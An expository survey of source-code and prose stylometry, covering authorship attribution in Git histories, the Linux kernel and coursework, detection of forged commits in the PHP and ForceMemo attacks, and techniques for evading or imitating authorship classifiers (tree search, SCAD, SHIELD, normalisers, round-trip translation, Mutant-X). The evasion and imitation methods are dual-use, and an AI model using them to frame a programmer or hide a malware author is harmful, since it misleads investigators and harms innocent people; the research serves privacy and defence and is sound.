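Many projects keep their history in Git, a version control system that stores each change as a commit with its author's name. The command `git blame` lists who last changed each line of a file. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2019) used it to divide shared C++ files from GitHub into fragments, each a run of lines last changed by the same person. Among other things, they asked whether a company could identify an anonymous open-source contributor as one of its own programmers, since some employment contracts require permission for outside projects.

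The 2015 contest method, adapted to short fragments, identified the correct programmer among 104 candidates for about 50% of fragments. With every programmer weighted equally, accuracy was about 60%. Random guessing would be correct about 1% of the time.

An earlier preprint by Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) helps explain the errors. The average fragment had 4.9 lines, compared with about 70 for a contest file, and in one sample more than half of the fragments were a single line. A single line produces a tiny syntax tree, and the average fragment had non-zero values for only about 90 of roughly 62,500 features. Misclassified fragments averaged 3.7 lines, versus 5.7 for correctly classified ones.

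An account usually holds many fragments, though, and an investigator can combine them. The method averages the probabilities that the classifier gives each candidate and then picks the highest average:

p̄(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a | xᵢ)

Here a is a candidate and x₁ to xₙ are the fragments. Suppose Ana wrote three fragments under one account, and the classifier gives these probabilities, with the rest going to other candidates.

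| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Fragment 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Fragment 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The classifier attributes two of the three fragments to the wrong person when it takes them separately. Averaging its results for all three gives the right answer, Ana, because the wrong answers are weak and name different people.

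The published paper reports much higher accuracy for pooled fragments than for single ones. In the preprint, accuracy among 106 programmers was 70% to 73% for single fragments, 95% for pairs and 99% for groups of 15. Even a deliberately crude classifier, which correctly attributed about 38% of single fragments, reached 99% with groups of 50.

A suspicious employer would probably get lower accuracy than the preprint reports. Fragments from one project could end up in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could match them by the project's subject. A side experiment supports this concern. When Dauber and colleagues merged the features of neighbouring fragments, accuracy rose only a little, but it rose a lot when they merged fragments at random. They acknowledge that random merging may inflate accuracy by spreading code for one function across the merged groups, although it also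 gives a more representative sample of each person's style.

A programmer could prevent pooling by opening a new account for every contribution, but some single fragments would still be identifiable. In the preprint, answers with at least 40% of the trees' votes were right nearly 90% of the time.

### Work context

Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2021), in *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, measured how much a classifier depends on a programmer's surroundings. Their network takes paths through the syntax tree as its input. In a function that begins `int square(int x)`, one path starts at the name `square`, goes up to the method declaration, and comes down through the parameter declaration to `x`. The network receives the two names and the path between them:

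(square, name ↑ method declaration ↓ parameter declaration ↓ name, x)

It combines many such triples into one embedding of the code, then gives each known developer a probability. The same representation works for any language with a parser, so nobody has to design a new feature list for each one. The researchers also trained a random forest on how often each name and path occurs.

On an existing set of Java files by 40 developers, the network was right 97.9% of the time and the forest 98.5%. But each developer in that set had a separate project, and files from every project appeared in both training and testing. Bogomolov and colleagues call a programmer's surroundings the work context, which includes the part of the program someone works on, the project's naming conventions and utility functions, the team's style guide and the programming tools. In the Java set, context differed between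 developers and stayed the same for each developer, so a classifier could use it to tell them apart. An investigator often has suspects who share a work context, or a suspect whose signed code was written in a different one.

To separate the two effects, the researchers took about 348,000 methods (named blocks of code) from IntelliJ IDEA, a large Java program that hundreds of developers have worked on since 2004. They used only newly created methods, which have a clear author, and split the same methods into training and test sets in nine ways. In the strictest split, all of a developer's methods in any one top-level folder went into the same set. In the loosest, this rule applied only to folders nine levels down, so closely related code could appear in both sets.

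| Split | Network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Folders nine levels down stay whole | 48% | 42.2% |
| Top-level folders stay whole | 22% | 19.6% |

The paper's summary compares the 22% with the 98% on the older Java files. But the older test used whole files and kept every developer in a separate project, so several things changed at once. The drop from 48% to 22% is better evidence of how context affects the results, because the methods and developers stayed the same and the amount of training data barely changed. Even that drop may understate the effect, since distant folders of one program still share conventions and a general purpose.

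The paper gives the number of developers as 21 in one place and 26 in another, so random guessing would be right 4% to 5% of the time. The classifier's 22% accuracy is about five times that. Some habits evidently carry over, but the classifier would usually identify the wrong colleague.

In *Supervised Authorship Segmentation of Open Source Code Projects*, Dauber, Erbacher and colleagues (2021) went further and trained their classifier only on other projects. For each part of a program's syntax tree, it picked one of the project's known contributors or "someone else". It was right for 36% of the parts in the 29 test projects. Using predictions about where authorship changes within the tree raised this to 49%, and accuracy was 70% for parts with at least 33 nodes. These figures are higher than Bogomolov's 22%, but most of the difference could come from the candidate lists, which covered only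 the known contributors to one project.

### Drift over time

Bogomolov and colleagues also sorted each developer's methods by date and split them into ten equal groups, most of which covered four to 12 months. They trained a model on one group and tested it on later ones. Accuracy fell as the gap between groups grew, by more than a factor of three over the longest gaps. Two other large Java projects, Gradle and Mule, showed the same pattern for both time and context.

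Style had seemed much more stable in contest code, but a company developer, unlike someone who re-enters the same contest, may change teams, adopt a new library or follow a revised style guide. The researchers note that IntelliJ IDEA itself changed over the years, so the fall in accuracy isn't purely due to changes in personal habits. Whatever the cause, signed code from five years ago gives an investigator a poor sample of how someone writes now.

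### Formatters, style guides and borrowed code

Automatic formatters remove part of a programmer's style even when the programmer isn't trying to hide. In *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification*, Balla, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli (2024) found that their classifier's accuracy on Python code fell from 68% to 53% after they ran the formatter Black, and to 50% after minification, which makes code as compact as possible. The classifier used concrete syntax trees, which keep punctuation and other details that abstract syntax trees leave out. With abstract trees, accuracy on the original code was 51%. Black therefore removed most of the advantage of the extra detail but left the structural habits mostly intact.

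*Stylometry for real-world expert coders* describes an experiment by Kurtukova, Romanov and Shelupanov in which accuracy was 95% for inexperienced programmers and below 50% for experts who followed coding standards. In contests, however, more successful programmers were easier to identify. Skill may give people more distinctive habits that teamwork then suppresses, which would explain both results, but nobody has tested this directly. The paper's own model did somewhat better with experts. It was right 69% of the time for short Python fragments with five candidates, and 71% of the time with five people it had not trained on. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

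Shared files also create errors in the labels. `git blame` credits the last person to touch a line, so someone who reindents a colleague's function can become its recorded author. It also credits code copied from another project to the person who copied it. Bogomolov and colleagues cite research on open-source Java projects in which up to 20% of methods may be copies. They also warn about code generated by programming tools. When a label is wrong, a classifier that recognises the line's original author is marked wrong, while learning to match the mislabelled style raises its score.

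### Student coursework

Coursework has fewer shared files, yet accuracy can be even worse. Yemets and Horváth fine-tuned CodeBERT in the same way on contest entries and on student programs from a technical university. For each person, they tested on tasks that were not in that person's training data.

| Data | Candidates | Top-1 accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, most active entrants | 10 | 92.6% | 10% |
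| Contest, most active entrants | 1,000 | 70.7% | 0.10% |
| Contest, 2022, ten solutions each | 636 | 27.9% | 0.16% |
| Contest, 2018, ten solutions each | 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.10% |
| Coursework, set tasks | 690 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Coursework, open projects | 812 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

CodeBERT was about 700 times better than chance with 1,000 active contestants but no better than chance with students. Its accuracy with students was 0.06%, against 0.12% expected from guessing. With only 2,487 open-project submissions in all, that gap is at most one or two files, too few to show that it did worse than guessing.

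The tests on students and contestants differed in the amount of data as well as the setting, so the results don't show that students have no recognisable style. The active contestants had entered many rounds, while the 690 students handed in 2,345 set tasks, or 3.4 each, and the 812 students handed in about 3.1 open projects each. With at least one task held back for testing, CodeBERT typically had only about two programs from which to learn a student's habits.

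Accuracy fell with less code per person, from 70.7% for the most active contestants to 11.3% for 1,000 contestants with ten solutions each. The two groups came from different archives, so the amount of code may not explain the whole drop. The choice of model also matters. On the 1,600 contestants from the 2015 experiment, with eight training files each, Bogomolov's forest reached 94.8% and the path-based network only 79.3%, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on too few files. A large neural classifier is thus a poor choice when there are three programs per person, and Yemets and Horváth compared only neural models on coursework.

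Still, lack of data can't be the whole explanation. A companion benchmark they report varied the number of files per person. With five files each, accuracy was 53.5% for 210 contestants and 4.3% for students. Accuracy rose to 93.7% for contestants with 13 files each, but only to 7.8% for students with 15.

Yemets and Horváth suggest several reasons, though they didn't test them separately. Students share task descriptions, examples and sometimes a template, so their programs resemble one another, whereas contestants bring their own templates, which make each contestant's code more consistent. Students' habits are also still changing, and someone who writes C for one task and Java for the next may look like two people. Assignments are short, and some students copy or get help, in which case the name on the submission is not the author's.

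In the companion benchmark, the best model did attribute some coursework correctly. It matched 17.6% of programs to the right student in a group of 100, and 37.0% in a Python course with 500 students, where chance is 0.2%. In a Java course with 97 students, it matched only 1.7%, barely above the 1% expected by chance. Python contest code is no easier to attribute than C++ contest code, so the difference probably comes from the courses rather than the languages.

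The results on the two full assignment sets are discouraging for teachers, even when the model only has to decide whether the same student wrote two programs. Verification had an AUC of 0.50 on both sets, no better than chance. Letting the model answer only when it was most confident didn't help on these assignments either.

### Commits to the Linux kernel

Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, got a very different result when they studied the Linux operating system kernel. They collected 398,505 commits by 4,474 developers from 2005 to 2026. Each commit has a message and a diff, which lists the lines added and deleted. The researchers removed email addresses, web links and sign-off lines from the messages, replaced numbers in the code with placeholders, and then trained UniXcoder with a contrastive loss.

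For the test they used 672 developers who were absent from the training data, with ten same-author pairs and ten different-author pairs for each.

| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Code only | 0.907 |
| Message only | 0.931 |
| Both | 0.932 |

Commit messages reveal slightly more about the author than code does, and adding the code to the message hardly improves identification. The gap is larger for small changes, where the diff may contain only a line or two but the message is still a sentence in the developer's own words. A developer who disguises only their code therefore leaves the more revealing part unchanged.

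Verification can work on short commits even though naming students failed, partly because verification is an easier task. Even with an AUC of 0.93, if an investigator compared an unsigned commit with one commit from each of 690 candidates, an average of about 48 wrong candidates would score above the right one.

That can't be the full explanation, because verification failed on the coursework too. The prose in the commit messages doesn't explain much either, since the model reached 0.907 on code alone. Each developer's long history probably matters more. The training data held 278,027 commits by 3,131 developers, or about 89 each, so the model had many examples of how one person's changes vary. Kernel developers are also more experienced than students and don't all start from the same assignment.

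Some of the 0.93 may come from shared subject matter, however. Developers often work on the same subsystem for years, so two commits about one network driver are more likely to share an author. The training method can compare commits within a single subsystem to discourage reliance on topic, but Ravich and Fire say that a subsystem is only a rough guide to topic. They also didn't filter out commits written with AI help, and don't know how those affect the result.

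### Forged commits in PHP and ForceMemo

The kernel model can also be used to look for impostors. A detector measures the distance between each new commit's embedding and those of recent commits under the same name. It scores small changes by their messages, large ones by their code, and those in between by both. It then ranks commits from most to least unusual so that a person can check the top of the list, but it doesn't identify the impostor.

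Ravich and Fire tested the classifier on two real attacks without retraining it. In March 2021 attackers added two commits to PHP, a widely used programming language, under the names of its maintainers Rasmus Lerdorf and Nikita Popov. The commits claimed to fix typos but contained a backdoor that would have let outsiders run code on affected servers. Other maintainers noticed the backdoor before any release included it.

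The detector ranked 26,680 commits attributed to PHP maintainers. A reviewer would have reached the first forgery after 248 genuine commits and the second after 274, about 1% of the way through the list. If the detector had used only the code, the reviewer would have had to check 11,700 genuine commits before finding either one. The reduction in work is useful, but 274 of the first 276 alarms would have been false, and two forgeries are too few to estimate how often the method succeeds.

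In the 2026 ForceMemo campaign, attackers used stolen credentials to alter existing commits in hundreds of Python projects. They replaced the code with a backdoor, kept the victim's name and the original date, and often used a bland commit message such as "Update README.md". Ravich and Fire examined 40 of the projects. For forgeries that the detector could score, a reviewer would typically have had to check one genuine commit before reaching the forged one. In the worst case, the reviewer would have had to check 126 genuine commits in a queue of 300, in a project where the victim's own commits were already large and erratic.

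The ForceMemo result is only partly about style, because the attackers inserted large blocks of encoded data that would look out of place in almost anyone's history. A scanner for such blocks might have caught them without knowing anything about the author. The detector could also score only 28 of the 62 forged commits in those projects, because the other accounts had too few earlier commits for comparison.

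## Experiments in disguising source code

The PHP and ForceMemo attackers used other developers' names, but many of their commits didn't fit the victims' habits. A more careful attacker would copy the victim's style too. An anonymous contributor usually only wants to stop anyone from recognising their own style.

Obfuscation changes a program so that a classifier fails to identify its author, while imitation makes the classifier attribute it to a specific other person. Papers on code often call these untargeted and targeted attacks. Imitation is harder because the classifier must pick one particular wrong author, and a malware author could use it to frame an innocent programmer. Tools such as Tigress are also called obfuscators, but they hide a program's author only as a side effect.

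How well a disguise works depends heavily on the author's access to the classifier. An author who can submit code and see a score for every candidate can tell whether each edit helped. An author who sees only the name the classifier picks can tell whether the disguise has worked, but not whether an edit has brought it closer to working. An author with no access can train a substitute classifier on public code and hope it makes the same mistakes. Most anonymous contributors have no access and may not even know who would investigate them.

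### Forgeries made by hand

Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, asked 28 programmers to forge someone else's style. Each participant studied contest programs by two authors and practised telling the two authors apart on ten new files. They then edited a program by one author to look like the other's work, without knowing how the classifier worked. When they thought they had finished, they could run the result through the classifier and keep editing.

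The researchers used the 2015 random forest as the classifier and trained three versions of it, on 5, 20 and 50 authors. The table shows the average results across the three versions.

| Result | First attempt | Final attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier named the intended person | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Classifier named anyone but the true author | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The participants had most of their success before they got any feedback, which is encouraging for a contributor who will never see the investigator's classifier. Their final versions hid the true author more often when there were more candidates, 76.6% of the time with five and 86.6% with 50.

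The edits were mostly small. Twenty-five participants renamed variables, 23 copied lines from the target's other programs, and 22 changed which libraries the program loaded. Only one made a major change to the design of a function. Small edits were enough because 55% of the classifier's features included a variable name, a library call, a macro (an abbreviation that the programmer defines) or a literal value. In the average forgery, 76.5% of the features were new or had a different value from the original.

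However, these participants were editing other people's programs, and contributors may find it harder to notice their own habits. The researchers had also removed the original programs from the training data. When they included the originals, the share of forgeries that hid the true author fell from 80.0% to 73.3%, so publishing a disguised copy is riskier if the original is already public under the contributor's real name.

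Simko and colleagues also showed the forgeries to 21 other programmers. Before the programmers knew that forgeries were present, 56.6% of the forgeries fooled them. After a warning, 23.7% did. One person noticed that a program loaded the library for `assert`, a command that checks assumptions, but never used it. The warning also made the programmers too suspicious, and their accuracy on genuine files fell from 92.7% to 76.2%.

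### Choosing edits by tree search

Quiring and colleagues automated the forging of coding style with 36 semantics-preserving transformations, which change how code is written but not what it does. Some convert between `for` and `while` loops or move a block into a new function. Others change data types, replace one output command with another, or copy a target's favourite variable names. The researchers ruled out adding junk code, which would look suspicious, and changing the layout, which any formatter can do.

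Choosing which edits to make is difficult because one edit may have no effect until another is in place. Suppose Ana wants the classifier to name Ben as the author of her code, and it currently gives Ben a score of 0.10. Changing her loop leaves the score at 0.10, and so does changing her output command, but making both changes raises it to 0.45. A search program that kept only the edits that immediately raised the score would discard both.

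Quiring and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. The root of the tree is the original code, and each branch adds one transformation. The search repeats these steps:

1. Pick a version of the code that has scored well or that the search has barely explored.
2. Try several sequences of up to five further transformations, and get the classifier's scores for the results.
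3. Add the new versions to the tree.
4. Pass the scores back up the tree, so that each earlier version has a record of where it led.

After a set number of rounds, the search keeps the first transformation with the best average score and starts again from the resulting code. It needs the classifier's scores, but not its training data or inner workings.

The researchers tested this on 1,632 C++ files by 204 contestants who had solved the same eight problems. Before the attack, their versions of the 2015 random forest and DL-CAIS were right 90.4% and 88.4% of the time, respectively. The attack reduced the accuracy of both to about 1%. The table shows how often the attack succeeded at imitation, which was tested with 20 of the contestants.

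| Goal | Random forest | DL-CAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Imitation, with two files by the target | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Imitation, without such files | 71.2% | 69.1% |

Most of the successful obfuscations changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Every altered program still passed the contest's tests, although passing doesn't prove that it always behaves like the original. Fifteen students and professionals tried to tell altered files from originals and were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

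Quiring and colleagues point out that the fall in accuracy to 1% does not make the programmers anonymous. The search stops as soon as the classifier gives someone else the highest score, so the true author could still be second. An employer who looks at the top five names might find the true author as often as before.

The search also had unlimited access to the real classifier's scores. When the researchers attacked a substitute classifier trained on different files by the same people, imitation of a chosen target worked against the real random forest 52% of the time. That rate is still high for imitation, but the substitute had the same design as the real classifier.

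### Three edits to one function

Ana's function from the contest section shows what such edits can and can't change. It originally looked like this:

```c
int sum_positive(int *a, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (a[i] > 0) {
            total += a[i];
        }
    }
    return total;
}
```

Suppose Ana renames everything, turns the `for` loop into a `while` loop, and replaces the `if` statement with a conditional expression:

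```c
int sp(int *v, int k) {
    int s = 0;
    int j = 0;
    while (j < k) {
        s += v[j] > 0 ? v[j] : 0;
        j++;
    }
    return s;
}
```

The function still returns the same sum, but many of its features have changed.

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the word `total` | 3 | 0 |
| Uses of `while` | 0 | 1 |
| If statement directly inside a block | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional expression directly inside an assignment | 0 | 1 |
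| Deepest nesting of loops and conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Uses of the word `int` | 5 | 5 |
| Loop counts up from 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Opening brace on the same line | Yes | Yes |
| Return statements | 1 | 1 |

A classifier that relies on names and common tree nodes might now attribute this function to Ben, who uses `while` and conditional expressions. But unlike Ana's function, Ben's loop counts down and his opening braces start a new line. A formatter would move Ana's braces, but she would have to notice that her loop's direction is a habit before she could reverse it.

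The effect on a real classifier can be larger than the table shows because features are connected. In Quiring's experiment, obfuscation typically changed only a few lines but altered about half of the random forest's features, partly because TF-IDF weighting spread each change over many features.

### Disguise without the classifier's scores

Liu, Ji and colleagues argue in *A Practical Black-box Attack on Source Code Authorship Identification Classifiers* that a real service would often return only a name. Their system, SCAD, therefore trains a substitute neural network on paths through syntax trees. SCAD has 37 rules for changing code, including some that Quiring's system lacks, such as reordering a function's arguments or wrapping a library call in a new function.

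SCAD uses the substitute's gradients to estimate which rule would help most. For a feature that a rule would increase, the score is

Sᵢ = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the feature, Fₜ is the substitute's confidence in the target author, and the sum covers every other author j. The score is zero unless increasing the feature makes the target more likely and the others less likely overall. If the two gradients are 0.2 and −0.3, for example, the score is 0.06. A similar formula covers features that a rule would reduce. SCAD adds up the scores for every feature a rule would change, applies the rule with the highest total and repeats. It then submits the result to the real classifier to see whether the predicted author has changed.

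In tests with 1,600 contestants and six classifiers, obfuscation succeeded more than 60% of the time. The success rate was above 30% in every setting, including imitation, and rose when the substitute and real classifiers had more authors in common. The 2015 random forest was the hardest classifier to fool.

Some simpler methods did much worse. On a sample of 100 files, Stunnix caused 5.6% to be misclassified, random rules 12.6%, and all the rules together 22.5%. Choosing edits with some model of the classifier therefore helps a good deal. Liu and colleagues admit that the classifiers remained more accurate than random guessing, so SCAD does not provide anonymity.

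A contributor can also add to the original code without changing it. *SHIELD* (Abuhamad, Jung and colleagues, 2023) inserts variables, loops and functions that don't affect the program's output. One example sets a variable to 10,000, then adds a loop that runs only while the variable is below zero. SHIELD repeatedly checks the classifier's scores to choose what to add, then runs an obfuscator over the whole file to make the additions hard to find and remove.

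SHIELD hid the author more than 98.5% of the time against six classifiers trained on code from 200 contestants. Attempts to imitate another programmer succeeded 66% to 88% of the time, with the highest rate when the attacker had samples of that programmer's code. However, SHIELD produces obfuscated code, which few open-source maintainers would accept, so it is more useful for showing how fragile the classifiers are than for protecting contributors.

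### Training classifiers on disguised code

An investigator can respond by training the classifier on disguised files labeled with their true authors. *RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does this for neural classifiers, using 23 coding habits that software can change automatically, such as how a programmer names variables or allocates memory.

RoPGen first rewrites a training program in the style of each of the other authors but keeps the original author's label. If Ana is one of 20 candidates, her program gets 19 imitations, all labelled "Ana". The network then has to find something about her code that survives the rewriting. RoPGen also makes versions with smaller changes and uses them to train parts of the network, each containing only some of the nodes in every layer. This is meant to stop the network from depending on a few easily changed clues. Training minimises the combined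 loss:

L = L_full + Σ L_part

The researchers tested RoPGen with DL-CAIS and a path-based network on four sets of C, C++ and Java files from contests and GitHub. On average, it reduced the success rate of imitation attacks by 22.8% and of obfuscation attacks by 41.0%. An obfuscation attack that had always worked would still work about 59% of the time after such a reduction. RoPGen trains on edits much like those in the attacks, so it may do less well against kinds of rewriting that the investigator did not expect.

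Liu and colleagues retrained classifiers on files from 250 programmers, adding disguised files that gave each person's code several different false styles. The classifiers got better at attributing disguised files but worse at attributing ordinary ones. As the share of disguised files rose to 60%, a random forest's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, and the accuracy of a system that combined a recurrent network with a forest fell from nearly 100% to about 70%.

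### Why perfect anonymity is impossible to compute

Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, set a stricter goal than misclassification. They adapt k-anonymity, a data privacy standard that requires each person to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. For code, the classifier must give the true author exactly the same confidence as at least k − 1 other candidates, and no single author may score highest. If k is 5, an investigator is left with at least five equally likely names.

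A contributor rarely knows which classifier an investigator will use, so the researchers ask whether a tool could make any program k-anonymous against every possible attribution method. They prove that no such tool can exist. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is an anonymiser Y that always succeeds and never changes what a program does. Ana writes program p and Ben writes program q.
2. If p and q behave identically, Y(p) and Y(q) must be the same text. Otherwise they would differ somewhere, perhaps in a single variable name, and an attribution method could say "Ana" whenever it found Ana's version and "Ben" when it didn't.
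3. If p and q behave differently, Y(p) and Y(q) must also differ, because Y preserves behaviour.
4. Anyone could therefore find out whether two programs are equivalent by running Y on both and comparing the texts.
5. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so Y cannot exist.

Even code that looks simple is hard to anonymise perfectly. Horlboge and colleagues give four C functions that all find the greatest common divisor of two numbers but differ in names, types, arithmetic and control flow. A perfect anonymiser would have to turn all four into identical text, and do the same for every other set of equivalent programs.

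The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it is less relevant to ordinary investigations because it counts any rule as an attribution method, even one that happens to contain the exact difference between Ana's and Ben's anonymised programs. A real investigator has to learn such a rule from signed samples. A tool might therefore still protect people against every classifier anyone is likely to build, or work perfectly for a restricted set of simple programs.

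### Measuring partial protection

The researchers propose k-uncertainty as a weaker goal. Instead of equal confidence values, it requires the k values closest to the true author's, including the author's own, to lie within a small interval. They turn this into a score:

u = 1 − (highest of the k values − lowest of the k values)

Suppose the classifier's confidence in four candidates is 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, and k is 3. If the author is the first candidate, the three values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so u is 0.3. If the author is the second, the values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, so u is 0.9. As a rule of thumb, the researchers consider protection adequate when u is above 1 − 1/n for n candidates, which is about 0.97 for 30 candidates.

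The score alone can be misleading. Suppose a classifier assigns the true author a probability of 6% and divides the remaining 94% equally among 29 others, about 3.2% each. The score is about 0.97, high enough to count as protected, yet the classifier still identifies the author correctly. Accuracy is therefore the better guide to whether a disguise has worked, though the score also shows how far ahead or behind the true author is.

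### What happens when the investigator expects a disguise

Horlboge and colleagues tested four kinds of disguise on C code by 30 contestants who had all solved the same eight problems. One was a 13-rule normaliser they wrote, which gives variables generic names such as `var_0`, reduces the range of data types and simplifies control structures. The others were Quiring's tree search, Stunnix and Tigress.

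On undisguised code, the 2015 random forest identified the programmer correctly 68.8% of the time and DL-CAIS 75.4%, compared with 3.3% for random guessing. Both classifiers did worse than in earlier tests, perhaps because the researchers had removed comments and layout and used C, which offers programmers fewer choices than C++.

The next table shows accuracy when the classifiers had trained only on ordinary code, and again after they had trained on disguised code.

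| Disguise | Forest, ordinary training | DL-CAIS, ordinary training | Forest, retrained | DL-CAIS, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliser | 20.4% | 14.6% | 53.3% | 52.9% |
| Tree search | 11.7% | 5.0% | 68.8% | 56.3% |
| Stunnix | 37.1% | 39.2% | 62.5% | 50.4% |
| Tigress | 3.3% | 3.3% | 24.6% | 12.1% |

Every disguise helps against an unprepared investigator, and Tigress reduces the classifier's accuracy to chance. The normaliser is perhaps the most practical disguise for a contributor, because it leaves code readable and doesn't need access to a classifier. It worked much better than applying all of SCAD's rules at once, possibly because it pushes everyone's code towards the same form, while SCAD's rules include opposites such as turning `for` into `while` and `while` into `for`. But the two experiments used different data, so the comparison is rough.

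Retraining the classifier on disguised code removed much of the protection. An investigator can produce this training code by running the same disguising tool on each suspect's signed files.

The table's figures after retraining for the normaliser and tree search are averages, however, because the researchers tested the classifiers on both the original and the disguised version of each file. If the retrained forest was still right about 68.8% of the time on the originals, it was right about 38% of the time on the normalised files. That is well above the 20.4% it managed without retraining, but the normaliser may have kept more of its effect than the table suggests.

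The researchers traced the classifiers' answers back to parts of the code and found that four kinds of clue had survived: text strings, the lines that load libraries, the choice of library functions, and the overall structure of the program. Even Tigress, which keeps text strings out of the file by having the program build them as it runs, left behind one empty function for each string, and a classifier could count these functions.

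Horlboge and colleagues then repaired these leaks one at a time. They removed the empty functions, padded the strings, loaded every standard library and added a call to each library function that anyone in the dataset had used. After retraining, accuracy fell to 7.1% for the forest and 5.8% for DL-CAIS, close to chance. But they could check each repair against the classifiers and knew which functions the other 29 people used, while a contributor to Tor, the anonymity network the paper gives as an example, would have neither advantage.

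### Rewriting with a language model

All of these tools make edits from a fixed list, while a language model can rename variables, rewrite comments and reorganise functions in one pass. *Untargeted Code Authorship Evasion with Seq2Seq Transformation* (2023) combines the two approaches. It uses examples produced by tree search to train StructCoder, a code-translation model, to rewrite programs so that a classifier fails to identify the author. In principle, a model trained this way could disguise a program without a new search each time.

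A general-purpose model that rewrites code may change what the program does. When Dipongkor and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one small change at a time, LeetCode rejected more than half of the rewrites. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a contributor would still need to test the rewritten code.

How well a model hides a contributor's style depends on how much of the work the contributor leaves to it. If Ana asks a model to reword her function, it may replace her names and loops. In a longer program, it may be less likely to change the text strings, the libraries or the order of the steps, which are the clues that survived normalisation. If she only describes what she wants and the model writes the code, far fewer of her own choices remain. Her corrections may still reveal something, and so may a commit message in her own words. In the Linux study, commit messages were slightly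 more revealing than code.

A classifier might also learn to recognise code written by a particular language model. An investigator would learn from a correct match which tool the contributor had used, but this would rule out few people if millions use it. The match could be more useful in a small team where only one person uses the tool.

To test whether AI rewriting protects anonymous contributors, researchers would need to give the investigator the same tool. Tigress also fooled a classifier trained only on human-written code, but it lost much of its advantage once the classifier had trained on its output. Researchers could have a current model rewrite code published under each candidate's name, retrain the classifier on the results, and test it on rewritten files it has not seen. They should also pool several files from one account, since weak clues can add up.

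## Experiments in disguising prose

A programmer who disguises code can run tests to check that it still works. Prose has no such test, so a writer has to judge whether a disguised text still means the same thing and sounds natural.

### Disguise by hand

In *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt asked ordinary people to disguise their writing. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and kept the 45 whose submissions met the requirements. Each participant supplied about 6,500 words of formal writing, such as essays and work reports, then wrote two new passages of about 500 words each. In the first, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how to do it. Before the second, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, then described their own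 day in McCarthy's style. The task took about an hour.

The researchers report that disguising prose cut the classifiers' accuracy from over 95% to roughly chance, though the strongest classifier, which used 557 features, stayed somewhat above chance. When they added Cormac McCarthy to the candidates, the classifiers attributed up to 67% of the imitations of his writing to him.

Disguise worked partly because people changed the features that the classifiers measured. Many participants said they had "dumbed down" their writing with shorter sentences and plainer words, and the passages confirm this. The simplest classifier used only a few features, including sentence length, syllables per word and two readability scores, so plainer writing changed most of them. The classifiers were also trained only on undisguised writing, so they had no examples of how each person writes when disguising their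 style.

Disguise did not cause all of the drop. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2022), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, point out that the original study had no control group. That study measured normal accuracy on people's existing writing, in which one person's samples often share a subject, but measured disguise on passages about something new. The replication had everyone describe a neighbourhood and randomly assigned them to write normally, hide their style or imitate McCarthy. With ten candidates, accuracy was about 40% for normal writing and 20% for either kind of disguise, compared with 10% for guessing. The groups had only 17 to 27 people each, but this is better evidence than the original drop to chance.

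Participants in both experiments were asked for only 500 words at a time. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2017) note in *A4NT* that even skilled authors find it hard to disguise their style consistently. A pseudonymous blogger would have to do it in every post, and an investigator can pool the posts in which the disguise slips. Writers can easily notice and change their sentence length, but few know whether they prefer "since" or "because".

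### Translation, word search and style transfer

Round-trip translation sends a text through another language and back, so that much of the wording comes from the software. Early results were poor. Brennan and colleagues found that a trip through one language typically cut the accuracy of two classifiers from about 65% to 50% and had less effect on a third. Translation could also ruin the meaning. After a trip through German and Japanese, a sentence from *The Road* about how whatever you put into your head stays there began "You are dead, that there always is set".

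Translation software has improved since then. When Wang and colleagues used a newer version of Google Translate, it reduced accuracy about as much as imitating McCarthy did. Most sentences kept their meaning, but some short ones came back unchanged, and the misspelling "optomistic" remained after translation into German and back. They also warn that a whistleblower would need software that works offline, because an employer or government that closely monitors internet traffic could see that someone had used an online translator.

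Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019), in *A Girl Has No Name*, disguise a text by searching through possible word substitutions. Their program, Mutant-X, uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate texts over many rounds:

1. It makes altered copies of the text by replacing words with near-synonyms.
2. It combines parts of some copies to make new ones.
3. It scores each copy on how weakly a classifier connects it to the true author and how well it keeps the original meaning.
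4. It uses the scores to guide further changes until the classifier names someone else.

Mutant-X reduced the classifier's accuracy by an average of 37% (ranging from 12% to 64%), compared with 14% for three earlier automatic methods. But it must query the investigator's classifier, and it did much worse when the investigator used a different classifier from the one it had queried. *Heuristic Authorship Obfuscation* (2019) describes another search method, which looks for a paraphrase that is statistically different enough from the original while changing as little as possible.

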